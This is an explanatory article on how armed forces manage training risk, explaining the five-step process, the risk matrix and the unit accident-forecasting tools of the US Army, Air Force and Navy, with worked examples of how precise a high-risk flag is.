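# Artificial intelligence in military risk management and training: where automated risk assessment helps and where it misleads commanders

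## How do armed forces manage risk in training?

In military risk management, commanders work out what could hurt their people or wreck their equipment, decide what to do about it, and then decide whether the remaining risk is worth accepting. They need to do this in training as much as in combat. Troops who are not deployed spend most of their time training, and training for war involves live ammunition, parachutes, night flying and long marches under load. Removing every danger would defeat much of the purpose, so someone has to accept some risk. Armed forces have written rules about who can accept it and what that person must consider first.

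The US Army published its first manual on risk management in 1998, and since then its commanders have mostly relied on experience, a printed matrix and a worksheet. Since about 2024 they have also had software that forecasts which units are likely to have accidents and estimates a soldier's chance of injury, as well as chatbots that can draft the worksheet. Whether these tools help depends on how well people manage risk without them.

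### How often training goes wrong

The US services officially call accidents "mishaps" and sort them into classes. Either the injury or the cost of the damage is enough to put a mishap in a class.

| Class | Injury | Damage (fiscal years 2020 to 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million |
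| C | Injury or illness that costs at least one further workday | $60,000 to just under $600,000 |
| D | Any other recordable injury or illness | $25,000 to just under $60,000 |

The cost thresholds were somewhat lower before fiscal year 2020 ($2 million for Class A), and the services have their own classes for smaller events, such as the Air Force's Class E. Class A counts combine deaths with costly damage, so a destroyed aircraft is a Class A mishap even if the crew survives.

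The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed these records for special operations forces, the units that train for raids, reconnaissance and similar missions. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2024) reports 3,624 on-duty accidents outside combat, from Class A to Class D, in fiscal years 2012 to 2022. About 80 percent happened in training. Roughly 86 of the training accidents were serious (Class A or B), and 48 people died in them. Parachuting accounted for about a third of the training accidents and 16 of the deaths.

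Those totals partly reflect how much units trained and how fully they reported accidents. The yearly number of training accidents ranged from about 120 to 402. Army officials told GAO that part of the rise in some years came from better reporting of minor accidents, and the 2020 figure was lower because units trained less during the pandemic. Parachuting had the most accidents, with about 922 reported among Army and Navy special operators over the eleven years. But these operators make more than 100,000 jumps a year, so they had fewer than one reported accident per thousand jumps.

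Human error made up about 86 percent of the reported causes in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps components, and equipment failure about 3 percent. GAO left the Air Force component out of this part of the analysis. The share attributed to human error was lower in the more serious accidents, at about 70 percent in Class A and 64 percent in Class B, compared with 87 percent in Class C and 86 percent in Class D. GAO also read the investigators' narratives of 40 serious accidents involving human error. Investigators cited a failure to follow training standards or procedures in 30 of them; overconfidence, complacency or indiscipline in 21; and supervision in 13. The safety centres could not supply a usable narrative for another 30 serious accidents.

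"Human error" is a broad label, though. A soldier who skips a check may be careless, exhausted or working for a sergeant who skips it too, and each cause needs a different remedy. Commanders can also act on such patterns. After a run of parachute deaths, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) suspended parachute training in 2015, rewrote its rules and made jumpers recertify. More than 60 percent of the parachute deaths in the eleven-year period occurred in the first four years. The drop fits the timing of the reforms, but GAO did not test whether they caused it.

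### The five steps and the form

All the US services use the same five steps to manage risk, and the Department of the Army's *Risk Management* (2021) describes them most fully. Planners first identify hazards, which are conditions that can cause injury, death or damage. The Army wants planners to trace how each hazard would cause harm. For example, a wet road (the source) makes a vehicle hydroplane (the mechanism), and the vehicle hits a tree (the outcome). Tripping does not count as a hazard because something made the person trip, so the planner should keep asking why until they find no further cause.

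Planners then assess each hazard by estimating how likely harm is and how severe it would be. In the third step, they develop controls, which remove a hazard or reduce its risk, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. The Army prefers controls that design the hazard out of the task, followed by changes to the work itself, such as rest breaks and rotation. Protective equipment is the last choice because the hazard is still there if the equipment fails. Leaders implement the controls in the fourth step through briefings, rehearsals and inspections.

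The fifth step is to supervise and evaluate. Leaders check that the controls stay in place, and afterwards they review whether the risk levels on the worksheet were right. The Army's reason for this review is that without feedback, leaders cannot know whether their forecasts were accurate or completely wrong. This applies just as much to a computer's forecasts.

When there is time to plan, the preparer records the steps on the Department of Defense's *Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet* (2020), or DD Form 2977. Each row covers one hazard and lists the part of the task it belongs to, the initial risk level, the control, how the unit will apply the control, who is responsible for it, and the residual risk, which is what remains once the controls are in place. Below the rows, the form has spaces for an overall risk level, a supervision plan, and a named officer's approval or disapproval of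 the event. The overall level cannot be lower than that of the worst single hazard, and a commander may set it higher if there are many small hazards. If the residual risk later rises above the approved level, work should stop until the approving officer agrees to continue.

### From heat to a risk level

The levels come from a matrix printed on the form.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
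|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (death, mission failure) | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical (severe injury or illness) | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate (minor injury, lost days) | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible (first aid) | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

In an invented example, a company sets out on a long road march on foot in midsummer, a week after its soldiers arrived from a cool climate. The hazard is heat. The Army's own example of a "frequent" event is a heat injury when unacclimatised soldiers go on a battalion run in extreme heat, so "frequent" is a fair rating here. Heat stroke puts people in hospital, which makes the severity "critical". A hazard that is both frequent and critical is rated as an extremely high risk.

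The planner then adds controls: the company postpones the march until the soldiers have adjusted to the heat, starts before dawn, shortens the route, puts water and ice at checkpoints, and has a medic follow in a vehicle. Several things would now have to go wrong at once for anyone to collapse from the heat, which matches the Army's description of "seldom". The severity stays critical because a soldier who gets heat stroke is still gravely ill. On the Army's scale, a seldom likelihood and a critical severity make the risk medium. The Army says highly effective controls can lower a risk from extremely high to medium if the unit carries them out.

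Because heat stroke can kill, a more cautious planner could write "catastrophic" where the first wrote "critical" and get a rating of "high" for the same march with the same controls. The probability words do not have firm meanings either. The Army ties "frequent" to about one harmful event in 500 exposures without proper controls, and "likely" to about one in 1,000, but it attaches no numbers to the other three. The services' theory also differs slightly, since the Army treats probability and severity as independent estimates, while the Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026) has the severity estimate influence the probability, though its matrix has the same cells as the Army's.

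### Who may accept the risk

Whether residual risk is rated medium or high determines which officer has the rank to accept it. That officer is called the risk acceptance authority. A leader who cannot reduce the risk to a level the commander will tolerate must pass the decision up the chain of command.

The rank required to accept a given level of risk varies from place to place. The Air Force sets no department-wide standard, though it forbids commanders to delegate a decision merely for convenience. One U.S. Army garrison lets a civilian director accept low and medium risk, reserves high risk for the garrison commander or, in the commander's absence, the deputy, and leaves extremely high risk to a general. The *Risk Management Worksheet* (2001) from Cadet Command, which trains officer cadets, assigned low risk to a battalion commander, moderate risk to a brigade commander and high risk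 to the commanding general or deputy, and allowed nobody to accept extremely high risk. If the heat march were rated medium, it would need a civilian director's signature under the garrison's rules and normally a colonel's under Cadet Command's. For special operations, SOCOM requires a signed assessment before any high-risk training starts and does not let oversight fall below the first lieutenant colonel or equivalent in the chain of command.

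The British Army's winter sports association, AWSA (2023), provides a risk assessment form for military alpine sport. The assessor scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and decides whether the result fits the "risk appetite" for the activity. If it does not, the assessor adds controls until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

### Where the manual process fails

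The most common complaint about the worksheet is that people fill it in just to get it done. Every event needs a form, last year's is already on the computer, and a lower risk rating needs only a signature from someone nearby. The Army tells planners not to reuse previous assessments "heedlessly", since even similar situations usually need changes. The Air Force reminds its people that writing hazards down is not the same as managing them. These warnings suggest that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is.

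A worksheet from the Army officer-training programme at the University of Kansas (2024) shows what the problem can look like. It was prepared in August 2024 for a cadet competition the following March that included a foot march. It lists twelve hazards and rates them all low, both before and after controls. Heat is not listed as a hazard, although the controls include ice stations and watching competitors for heat exhaustion. Two of the rows concern tornadoes. The matrix has no "low" rating for catastrophic hazards, so a planner can rate a tornado low only if they don't expect it to kill anyone. Twelve identical ratings did not help the approving officer see which hazard deserved attention, although the precautions look sensible and a March event in Kansas may well have been safe. A single form can't show how typical this is.

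GAO found a similar weakness at a much higher level of command. In 2022 SOCOM named seven kinds of training as high-risk, which brings them closer oversight, and officials told GAO that leaders had chosen them by professional judgement, without analysing accident trends. The list included sniper training, which had five reported accidents in eleven years, none of them serious. It left out tactical vehicle training, which had 83 accidents, 12 of them serious, and accounted for 10 of the 48 deaths. Raw counts don't adjust for the many miles special operators drive, but a simple tally of the records would have raised the question of whether vehicle training belonged on the list. From 2021 to 2023, SOCOM also completed only 18 of 30 planned observations, the less formal visits meant to catch problems early, though it carried out all 54 scheduled formal assessments of training.

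Some officers think the problem goes beyond careless form-filling. Major Courtney Zimmerman, an instructor at the Army's chemical defence school, argued in a Fort Leonard Wood bulletin in December 2024 that the Army's use of risk management is "broken" in operational planning. Zimmerman wrote that planning staffs raise individual risks but seldom state the risk to the force or the mission. Many officers think the five steps are for the home garrison, and it is unclear how to apply them in higher headquarters. Zimmerman wants one staff section to be responsible for the list of risks, with each risk tied to a phase of the operation and a decision the commander must make.

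Zimmerman offers no data, but two lieutenant colonels, John Gervais and Nathan Brookshire, describe a case in the same Fort Leonard Wood bulletin. In a large command exercise, a division's protection chief followed the Army's method, listing enemy aircraft and chemical weapons with their controls and residual risks, but the division kept taking losses that surprised its staff. They write that a general with 25 years of service learns from such a matrix that "War is dangerous," but not when or where the danger will come. Their complaint is about fighting an enemy, however, and they accept that the matrix works well from squad to company level, where much of the everyday risk in training lies. For a company planning a march in the heat, subjective ratings and copied forms look like the bigger problem.

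These practices provide a baseline for judging automated risk assessment. An automated system can improve on a list of dangerous activities that omits vehicles, even if it is sometimes wrong. But a risk rating alone does not identify the control for a particular hazard, the person who will carry it out or the officer who has accepted the remaining risk, as a properly used worksheet does.

### Three kinds of tool, and how to score them

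The Air Force's 2026 rules name AI-driven risk analysis as an opportunity to find hazards earlier. Three quite different products fall under that description.

A unit risk forecast rates how likely a whole squadron, ship or company is to have an accident or serious incident in a coming period. The US Air Force, Navy and Army have each built tools of this type. A "high" rating in a forecast means something different from a "high" rating in a risk matrix. The matrix rates one hazard in one activity and takes severity into account, while a forecast covers everything a unit might do over weeks or months. A commander therefore can't tell from a company's high forecast whether a particular march is dangerous.

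An individual injury score uses information about a soldier or recruit to estimate that person's chance of getting hurt. Unlike a unit forecast, it can point to someone who needs a lighter load or a slower build-up of training, but a commander might also use it for other purposes.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fills in the worksheet on request with hazards, risk levels and controls. Because the draft may contain no numerical forecast to check, its quality depends on whether it includes the hazards that matter, rates them sensibly and proposes controls the unit can carry out.

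Forecasts and scores, by contrast, can be checked against what happened, and three measures do most of the work. The base rate is how often accidents happen before anyone consults a model. Recall is the share of actual accidents that the model had flagged beforehand. Precision is the share of flags that an accident follows. With invented numbers:

1. An army has 1,000 units, and a model rates them all for the coming year.
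2. In that year 20 units have a serious accident, so the base rate is 2 percent.
3. The model had flagged 100 units as high-risk.
4. Of those 100 flagged units, 12 have an accident.
5. The other 88 flagged units do not, and their flags were false alarms.
6. Of the 900 units without a flag, 8 have an accident that the model missed.
7. The remaining 892 have neither a flag nor an accident.
8. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.
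9. Precision is 12 out of 100, or 12 percent.
10. A flagged unit's risk is therefore six times the base rate, yet 88 percent of flags come to nothing.

Flagging 100 units at random would catch about two of the 20 accidents, so the invented model does better than chance. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. A model that never flagged any unit would be useless, yet it would be right about 980 of the 1,000 units, or 98 percent, while the invented model is right about only 904.

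There is also a trade-off between recall and precision. Suppose the developers lower the threshold until the model flags 300 units and catches 17 of the 20 accidents. Recall rises to 85 percent, but precision falls to about 6 percent, and 283 commanders get a warning about a unit that has no accident. Developers should report both figures and calculate them from held-out data, which are records kept out of training and used only for testing, because a model can score very well on accidents that were in its training data.

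## How do the accident-risk forecasts for units work?

The American forecasts all compare units that had accidents with units that had none. Software identifies how the two groups differed shortly before the accidents, then checks which units now resemble the group that had them. The developers have to choose which events to count, which facts about a unit to use and how to turn those facts into a rating. The Army, Air Force and Navy chose differently, so a "high" rating from one service does not mean the same as a "high" from another. The Army's first version is the easiest to follow because it used a single fact about each unit.

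### The Army's email alert

The Army's Unit Risk Forecasting Tool came out of Project Prevention, a volunteer effort in a brigade of the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado. It counts serious incident reports, which commanders file after events such as drunk driving, violence and suicide-related behaviour. Some reports cover accidents, but training accidents are not the tool's main subject. The brigade had about 4,400 soldiers in 37 companies and units of similar size, according to Defense One's *How one Army infantry division is using data analytics to keep soldiers safe*.

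A captain in the brigade had logged its reports since 2021. In April 2024 DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the resulting dataset had 5,180 observations. That is exactly 37 companies times 140 weeks, so each observation was probably one company in one week. The data has to include quiet weeks too, because a model can't learn which conditions precede trouble without examples of conditions that don't.

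The team found that a company with two or more reports in three weeks had about a 20 percent chance of another in the current week. DVIDS reported that this was twice the rate for companies with no reports in that time. Lieutenant Colonels Jon Bate and Stephanie Hightower and Captain Caleb Gage, who described the tool for the Modern War Institute at West Point, said it was about three times the rate. They call the pattern the "momentum effect" and interpret it as a symptom of deeper problems, such as a stressful training cycle, toxic leadership or low morale.

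From 27 January 2024, the brigade used the pattern to trigger alerts. When a company reached two reports in three weeks, software emailed its leaders, along with chaplains, counsellors and substance abuse staff. Bate told Defense One that the brigade called 20 percent a "moderate" risk and responded to alerts with a "care surge", in which those specialists visited the company. By August 2024, the brigade had held about a dozen care surges in a year. At a 20 percent risk, four out of five alerts would be followed by a week with no new report.

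The word "momentum" suggests that one incident helps bring on the next, but the same pattern would appear if some companies had a higher risk of incidents all year. Suppose half the companies have a 5 percent chance of an incident every week, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and no incident affects any other. A company with incidents in at least two of the past three weeks very probably belongs to the higher-risk half, and its chance of an incident this week is 19 percent. A company with none could easily belong to either half, and its chance is 11 percent. These percentages are close to the figures DVIDS reported, even though the example includes no momentum.

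The alarm is useful under either explanation, but the commander's choice of remedy depends on which one is right. A chaplain's visit may help a company through a bad month but is unlikely to fix one that has been short of sergeants for two years. Recent trouble also seems to be a good predictor outside Fort Carson. In an MIT student project on ship accidents, Psichas and Ro found that the number of accidents in the previous 30 or 90 days was the most important variable in their models.

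### Three ways to calculate a forecast

A rule based only on past incidents can't be used to identify a risky company before its first incidents. So for version 2.0, the Fort Carson team took weekly data from Vantage, the Army's main data platform, for 28 weeks between July 2024 and January 2025, which gave them just over 800 data points. They added each company's numbers of officers, sergeants and junior soldiers, its average fitness score, the share of its soldiers medically ready to deploy, and whether it was a combat, support or headquarters unit. Then they ran the data through three kinds of model.

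**Logistic regression** estimates the chance of a yes-or-no event, in this case at least one serious incident in the next two weeks. The computer gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. In symbols:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of an incident, each x is a fact about the company, each b is that fact's weight, and a is a starting value. The computer picks the weights that best fit data from past weeks. Each fact multiplies the odds of an incident. A company with a 10 percent chance of an incident has odds of 1 to 9. If a recent run of incidents multiplies those odds by 2.25, they become 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance. If having plenty of sergeants then cuts the odds by a third, they fall to 1 to 6, or about 14 percent.

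**Poisson regression** uses its weights to estimate the average number of incidents to expect, and a standard formula turns that average into the chance of each possible count. A company with an average of 0.5 incidents per fortnight has a 61 percent chance of none, a 30 percent chance of exactly one and a 9 percent chance of two or more. These counts measure severity only loosely, because vandalism and a suicide attempt each count as one incident, although the makers say the forecast gives leaders a clearer picture of how severe the situation could become. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, while one bad night in town can produce several reports.

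**XGBoost** uses decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions. A tree might check whether a company has had two reports in three weeks, then whether it has fewer than one sergeant for every four junior soldiers. Each combination of answers leads to an estimate. One small tree makes a crude forecast, so XGBoost measures its errors, builds another tree to correct them, and repeats this, often for hundreds of trees. It then adds up their contributions to produce the final forecast.

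Trees are good at finding combinations of factors. The Fort Carson team found that having many junior soldiers did not predict trouble if the company also had enough sergeants to lead them. In a regression, an analyst has to think of that combination and add it to the formula, while XGBoost can find it from the data. But hundreds of trees are hard to read, and with little data they may fit chance patterns that will not recur. To check for this, the team trained XGBoost on 70 percent of its data and tested it on the other 30 percent, where it flagged almost all the units that had incidents but also raised many false alarms.

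Past incidents remained a strong predictor in version 2.0. Units with a higher ratio of sergeants to junior soldiers had fewer incidents, while average fitness made little or no difference. Bate also wanted to test whether a change of commander unsettles a company, but no database recorded these changes in a usable form. A lieutenant therefore went through the brigade commander's calendar and entered a one or a zero for each company and date.

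Fort Carson also produced a separate application that is easily confused with this one. Three analysts at division headquarters built this second application for filing serious incident reports and tracking their trends (Stars and Stripes, 2025). It forecasts how many reports to expect and when they might spike. Army Forces Command, which has more than 750,000 soldiers, chose to adopt it across its units, while Bate's team was still working to extend its own tool beyond the brigade.

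### The Air Force's monthly rating

The Air Force Safety Center (2026) announced its Unit Risk Forecasting tool on 14 January 2026. Despite the nearly identical name, it has a different purpose from the Army's: it forecasts accidents, from Class A down to Class E. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Safety Tool Forecasts Mishap Risk* reports, it covers more than 2,400 squadrons and rates each one low, medium or high for the coming month. It combines four sources of data:

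- the Air Force's accident database, with more than a decade of records
- a manpower system that lists the posts each unit should have
- the personnel records of military staff
- the personnel records of civilian staff

Analysts used these sources to build variables that earlier work had linked to risk or that they suspected were linked to it. They then used XGBoost to identify which ones helped predict accidents. Safety experts cut the resulting list of more than 50 to about 30 because some variables overlapped or were derived from others. Stephen Cook, a contractor on the project, told the magazine that using the model to determine which variables matter keeps analysts' bias out. This excludes only some of the bias, because people chose the candidate variables and made the final cut. Laura Pick, the Safety Center's chief analytics officer, said the team started with personnel and manpower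 data partly because "it's what we had access to."

The tool therefore has detailed information about who is in a squadron and much less about how hard they are working. The team wants to add operational tempo, but no single measure of it suits every type of unit. For now, the time of year may partly indicate tempo. Pick said the top risk drivers are generally seasonal, because many squadrons' missions and workloads vary with the season.

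Other factors include the time since the last accident, the percentage of officers, and the gap between how many enlisted people a squadron has and how many it should have. The commander's time in post also matters. Risk is higher under a new commander, falls as that person settles in, and may rise again when they become too comfortable. A regression with one weight for time in post could not capture this pattern, but a decision tree can because it can treat the early, middle and late months differently.

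These variables may help predict accidents without causing them. For example, a squadron's percentage of officers is probably a good indicator of whether it flies aircraft or repairs them, so replacing a few officers with sergeants would change the forecast without making anyone safer.

An invented maintenance squadron at the end of June illustrates how XGBoost calculates a forecast. The squadron has 255 enlisted people for 300 posts, its commander arrived six weeks ago, and it had a minor accident in May. Suppose 4 percent of all squadrons have an accident in an average month. XGBoost adds numbers on a scale based on odds, but this example uses percentage points because they are easier to follow.

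| Step | Question and answer | Change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Average for all squadrons | | 4.0% |
| Tree 1 | Summer month, and an accident in the past 90 days? Yes to both | +2.0 | 6.0% |
| Tree 2 | More than 10 percent short of enlisted staff, under a new commander? Yes to both | +1.5 | 7.5% |
| Tree 3 | Many civilian staff with long service? Yes | −0.5 | 7.0% |
| Trees 4 to 300 | Many small corrections | +1.0 | 8.0% |

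If the cut-off for a high rating is 6 percent, this squadron is rated high. Its risk is twice the average, but it still has a 92 percent chance of getting through July without an accident. In the real tool, about a quarter of squadrons are rated high and more than half are rated low. The Safety Center reports that the high-rated quarter had 82 percent of Class A mishaps.

The commander would see the rating on a dashboard with the squadron's top five drivers, in order: for example, the season, the May accident, the staff shortage, the new commander and the share of officers. The Air Force Safety Center's *Unit Risk Forecasting Tool* also shows factors that lower the risk. Each driver comes with an explanation and suggested measures. Safety staff wrote this advice, and Pick stressed that AI did not generate it. The software selects which prepared advice appears, so a commander gets suggestions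 for staff shortages in general and has to work out how they apply to the squadron.

Our invented commander can't change the season or the accident in May, but can still put an experienced supervisor on the night shift, postpone some work, or show the wing's leaders the staff shortage and ask for more people. The Safety Center expects commanders to use the tool for requests like this, including requests for money and schedule changes. A second page lets senior officers compare all the squadrons under them, which Pick said is useful to someone taking over a wing without a good briefing from the previous commander. A third page lets users explore the accident records.

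The Safety Center calls the tool a "proof-of-concept" and says it is "not a mishap predictor", comparing it to a weather forecast. Since a weather forecast is also a prediction, the Center presumably means that the tool estimates a level of risk without naming the day, place or kind of accident. The tool receives new data every month, and variables that stop predicting accidents will drop out. The team hopes to forecast two months ahead and to build a separate aviation model that uses flying and maintenance data.

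### The Navy's two axes

The Navy's interest in forecasting dates from 2017, when the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships within about two months and 17 sailors died. One recommendation that followed was to use existing data to spot ships at risk. In an early attempt, Musquiz and Roach's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Surface Ship Safety Predictive Analysis*, used linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships, and found no statistically significant predictors of accidents.

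By 2022 a Navy team had identified six kinds of data that seemed closely related to a ship's risk. The most important was the daily attendance report, Bud Couch, a safety officer for the surface fleet, told Defense News (2022). In many past accidents and near misses, the person who usually did a key job was away and someone less experienced had stepped in. On one ship that fired a high-explosive round over another, the chief who normally stood the watch was ashore. The team also found that new sailors need 90 to 180 days to adjust to a crew, so filling empty posts just before a deployment did not reduce risk.

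The Navy's current models are based on the same reasoning. The Naval Safety Command's *Advanced Modeling* (2025) describes the model for ships, and a companion aviation sheet with the same title and year describes the one for squadrons. Both models represent each unit as a single dot on a graph.

The horizontal axis is "operational volatility", which adds together how busy the unit is, how much that changed from the month before, and what share of its people joined or left each month over the past year. The vertical axis is experience, measured as the total days people have spent assigned to operational ships or squadrons and counted separately for groups from the commanding officer down to junior enlisted sailors. Risk is lowest at the bottom left, so the experience axis presumably runs from a lot of experience at the bottom to very little at the top.

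| | Ships | Aviation squadrons |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents the model learns from | Collisions, groundings and allisions (striking a fixed object) since 2012 | Class A and B flight mishaps and Class A to C ground mishaps since 2017 |
| How busy the unit is | Share of days under way | Share of days with flying, and flights per month |
| Source for activity | Fuel-use records | Flight-hour records and the deployment cycle |

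A second ship model covers engineering and maintenance accidents. All the models also use personnel and safety records.

Two axes are easier to take in than 30 variables, but adding different measures together hides some detail. If the Navy simply added percentages, a ship that was under way on 60 percent of days, with a 5-point change since last month and 5 percent crew turnover, would score 70. So would a ship that was under way on 35 percent of days after a 25-point jump, with 10 percent turnover. The first crew may need rest, while the second may need time to practise together. Because the dot alone can't show this difference, the Navy's monthly briefing for ships also lists the factors behind each at-risk ship's position and shows the two previous months for comparison.

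The model colours a unit's dot green if the unit has no similarities to units that had accidents, yellow if it has some, and red if it has many. The Naval Safety Command says its models can distinguish a "Mishap Unit" from an "Excellent Unit" in data not used to train them. Separating the worst from the best is easier than ranking the ordinary ships in between, where most commanders would want help.

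The Navy is stricter than the Air Force about what to call the result. It says the model does not "predict or forecast" an accident and compares a red dot to a car's "check engine" light, which signals the need for an inspection but doesn't identify the fault or mean that the car will break down. A red dot means that a ship resembles others that ran aground or hit something, but many ships with inexperienced crews and changing schedules do neither. Even so, the Navy is forecasting risk, since the resemblance is worth reporting only because it makes an accident more likely.

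The comparison shows senior officers how to use the dots. The Navy treats a red dot on a ship they were already worried about as independent confirmation, but they should look more closely if the dot marks a ship they weren't watching. The Naval Safety Command accepts that commitments usually set a ship's tempo, so the remaining options are closer oversight, more frequent checks and better timing of crew changes.

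### Tools that describe, and plans abroad

Some safety dashboards show past accidents without forecasting future ones. *USACRC launches new mishap prevention tool for aviation units* (Hughes, 2024) describes the Army's aviation dashboard, which lets safety officers sort several decades of Class A to C accidents by aircraft type, unit, place, time and cause. An officer can use it to find out which accidents have been most common with a particular helicopter, but must still judge whether next month will be more dangerous than this one.

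Singapore has the closest foreign equivalent to the American forecasts. *Leveraging Digital Technology and Research to Enhance Safety of National Servicemen* (2022), from the defence ministry (MINDEF), sets out a plan for an Enterprise Safety Information System that would combine safety reports with training, medical, maintenance and personnel data, predict probable accidents and recommend action. The ministry aimed to have it fully working by 2023. The planned system is broader than the Air Force's tool, which has no medical or maintenance data yet. MINDEF's *Safety Enhancements from Second External Review Panel on SAF Safety* documents a more modest use, analysing trends in reports of hazards and near misses since mid-2021. Defence minister Ng Eng Hen later said that AI able to flag high-risk activities in training still needed testing, according to Stomp's *SAF looking to AI to reduce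 training risks, says Ng Eng Hen*.

South Korea's army has digitized its risk assessment, but its system does not predict accidents. Since 2020 it has phased in ARAS, a system on the military intranet that units of battalion size and above must use before training. In *A Study on the Development Directions of the AI-Based ARAS*, Kim (2026) objects that people still supply the scores, that two assessors often rate the same exercise differently, and that past accidents do not feed into later assessments. Kim proposes separate models for different kinds of risk, another model to combine their forecasts, and an estimate of the result's uncertainty. The proposal is based on a review of others' research, and Kim leaves building a prototype to future work.

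## How often is a unit flagged as high-risk followed by an accident?

High-risk flags are rarely followed by a serious accident. By the Air Force's own figures, fewer than 1 percent of high ratings precede a Class A mishap in the month they cover. About one in five of the Army's email alerts is followed by another incident, a higher rate mainly because the alerts cover much more common events. The Navy has not published enough data to calculate a rate.

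### What the Air Force has published

The Air Force Safety Center and Air & Space Forces Magazine report results for three classes of accident. About a quarter of forecasts are high-risk and more than half are low-risk, which leaves less than a quarter for medium. The medium column below was calculated by subtraction.

| Class | After a high rating | After a medium rating | After a low rating | Risk under a high rating, compared with average |
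|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 18% | 0% | 3.3 times |
| B | About 90% | About 10% | 0% | 3.6 times |
| E | 76% | About 16% | 7.8% | 3.0 times |

The last column divides the share of accidents by the share of forecasts. For Class A, 0.82 divided by 0.25 is about 3.3, so a squadron rated high has about 3.3 times the average risk of a Class A mishap that month. Its risk is about 14 times that of squadrons not rated high, which account for three-quarters of the forecasts and 18 percent of the Class A mishaps. Both numbers are correct, but anyone quoting one should name the comparison group.

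A medium rating gives little assurance that a squadron is safer than average. Medium-rated squadrons accounted for 18 percent of Class A mishaps and less than 25 percent of the forecasts, so their risk was at least 0.7 times the average and possibly above it. A low rating is better at identifying safer squadrons. Even for minor Class E events, low-rated squadrons had less than a sixth of the average risk.

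The Safety Center writes that the Class B result "proves" the tool can reliably give commanders early warning, but that result is a recall figure. A commander who has just received a high rating needs to know the precision, which also depends on how common accidents are.

### What a high rating means for one squadron

The tool issues a monthly forecast for each of 2,400 squadrons, or 28,800 forecasts a year, and about 7,200 of them are high-risk. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force’s costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024), the Air Force averaged almost 27 Class A aviation mishaps a year, in the air and on the ground, from fiscal years 2019 to 2023.

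For other accidents, the Air Force Safety Center's *FY25 Occupational Safety Mishap Slides* (2025) show an average of about seven Class A mishaps a year on duty and nearly 38 off duty over the same five years. Most of the off-duty deaths were in private cars or on motorcycles. It is unclear from the Safety Center's accuracy figures whether off-duty accidents count, and including them changes the result a good deal. The table assumes each accident happens in a different squadron and month.

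| Accidents counted | Class A mishaps a year | Number after a high rating | Chance after a high rating | Chance after any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation only | 27 | 22 | 1 in 325 | 1 in 1,067 |
| All on-duty | 34 | 28 | 1 in 258 | 1 in 847 |
| On-duty and off-duty | 71 | 58 | 1 in 124 | 1 in 406 |

The middle row is the most useful for planning training, since postponing an exercise doesn't prevent off-duty accidents such as weekend motorcycle crashes. Precision in that row is about 0.4 percent. The Air Force also averaged about 52 Class B mishaps a year, 41 in aviation and 11 in other on-duty work, and about 47 of them would follow a high rating. Including these raises precision only to about 1 percent, meaning that about 1 high rating in 97 precedes a serious accident of either class.

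Suppose a squadron gets a high rating every month of its commander's two-year tour. At 1 in 258 a month, the chance of at least one on-duty Class A mishap in that time is about 9 percent. Most such commanders would therefore finish their tours without one. They couldn't tell from experience whether the tool worked, because they would probably have had no mishap even if it were useless.

The ratings are more useful to headquarters. About 600 squadrons are rated high at any moment, and over a year squadrons with that rating account for 28 of the 34 on-duty Class A mishaps. An inspectorate that can visit only a quarter of the force would do far better using this list than choosing squadrons at random.

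These odds also change with the number of accidents, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Scripps News' *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows* reports 19 Air Force aviation Class A mishaps in fiscal year 2025 and 25 in fiscal year 2026 by 29 July. The 2025 total was the lowest in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. With 19 accidents, the chance of an accident after a high-risk rating drops from 1 in 325 to about 1 in 460. With the 29 that Air Force Times reported for 2023, it rises to about 1 in 300. A commander would not notice the difference, but it is a reason to use an average over several years, as the Safety Center's spokesman recommended to Scripps News for judging accident trends.

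The chance is higher for minor accidents. If the Air Force had 5,000 Class E mishaps a year (an invented figure), 3,800 of them would fall in the 7,200 months with a high rating. A high rating could then mean something like an even chance of a small accident. The same rating can be a decent forecast of a minor injury and a very weak forecast of a death, and a dashboard that displays only "high" doesn't show the commander which one to have in mind.

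### Why the Army's alert is right more often

Bate told Defense One that the risk after an alert is at least 20 percent, so up to four in five alerts are false alarms for that week. The alert's precision is still about 50 times that of an Air Force high rating for on-duty Class A mishaps.

The Army's alert is no better at telling units apart than the Air Force's ratings. Its flagged companies have two or three times the risk of companies without recent incidents, while the Air Force's high-rated squadrons have 14 times the Class A risk of the rest. Fort Carson's alerts are more often followed by an incident because the incidents they predict are more common. Companies without an alert still had a 7 to 10 percent chance of an incident each week, so a commander can notice when that risk doubles or triples.

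However, the alert probably misses most incidents. The brigade's 37 companies have 1,924 company-weeks in a year. A generous assumption is that a tenth of those weeks had an alert. At 20 percent, about 38 of the 192 alert weeks would bring another incident. The other 1,732 weeks, at 7 to 10 percent, would bring between about 115 and 173. Recall would then be between 18 and 25 percent, and lower if alerts were rarer. A rule based on recent incidents gives no warning when a company's first incident in months is a suicide attempt.

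The XGBoost version, by contrast, misses few accidents but raises many false alarms. In their Modern War Institute article, the developers refer to a "relatively high false positive rate", meaning that the model flags a relatively large share of the units that have no accident. This is easy to confuse with low precision, which means that a small share of the flagged units later have an accident.

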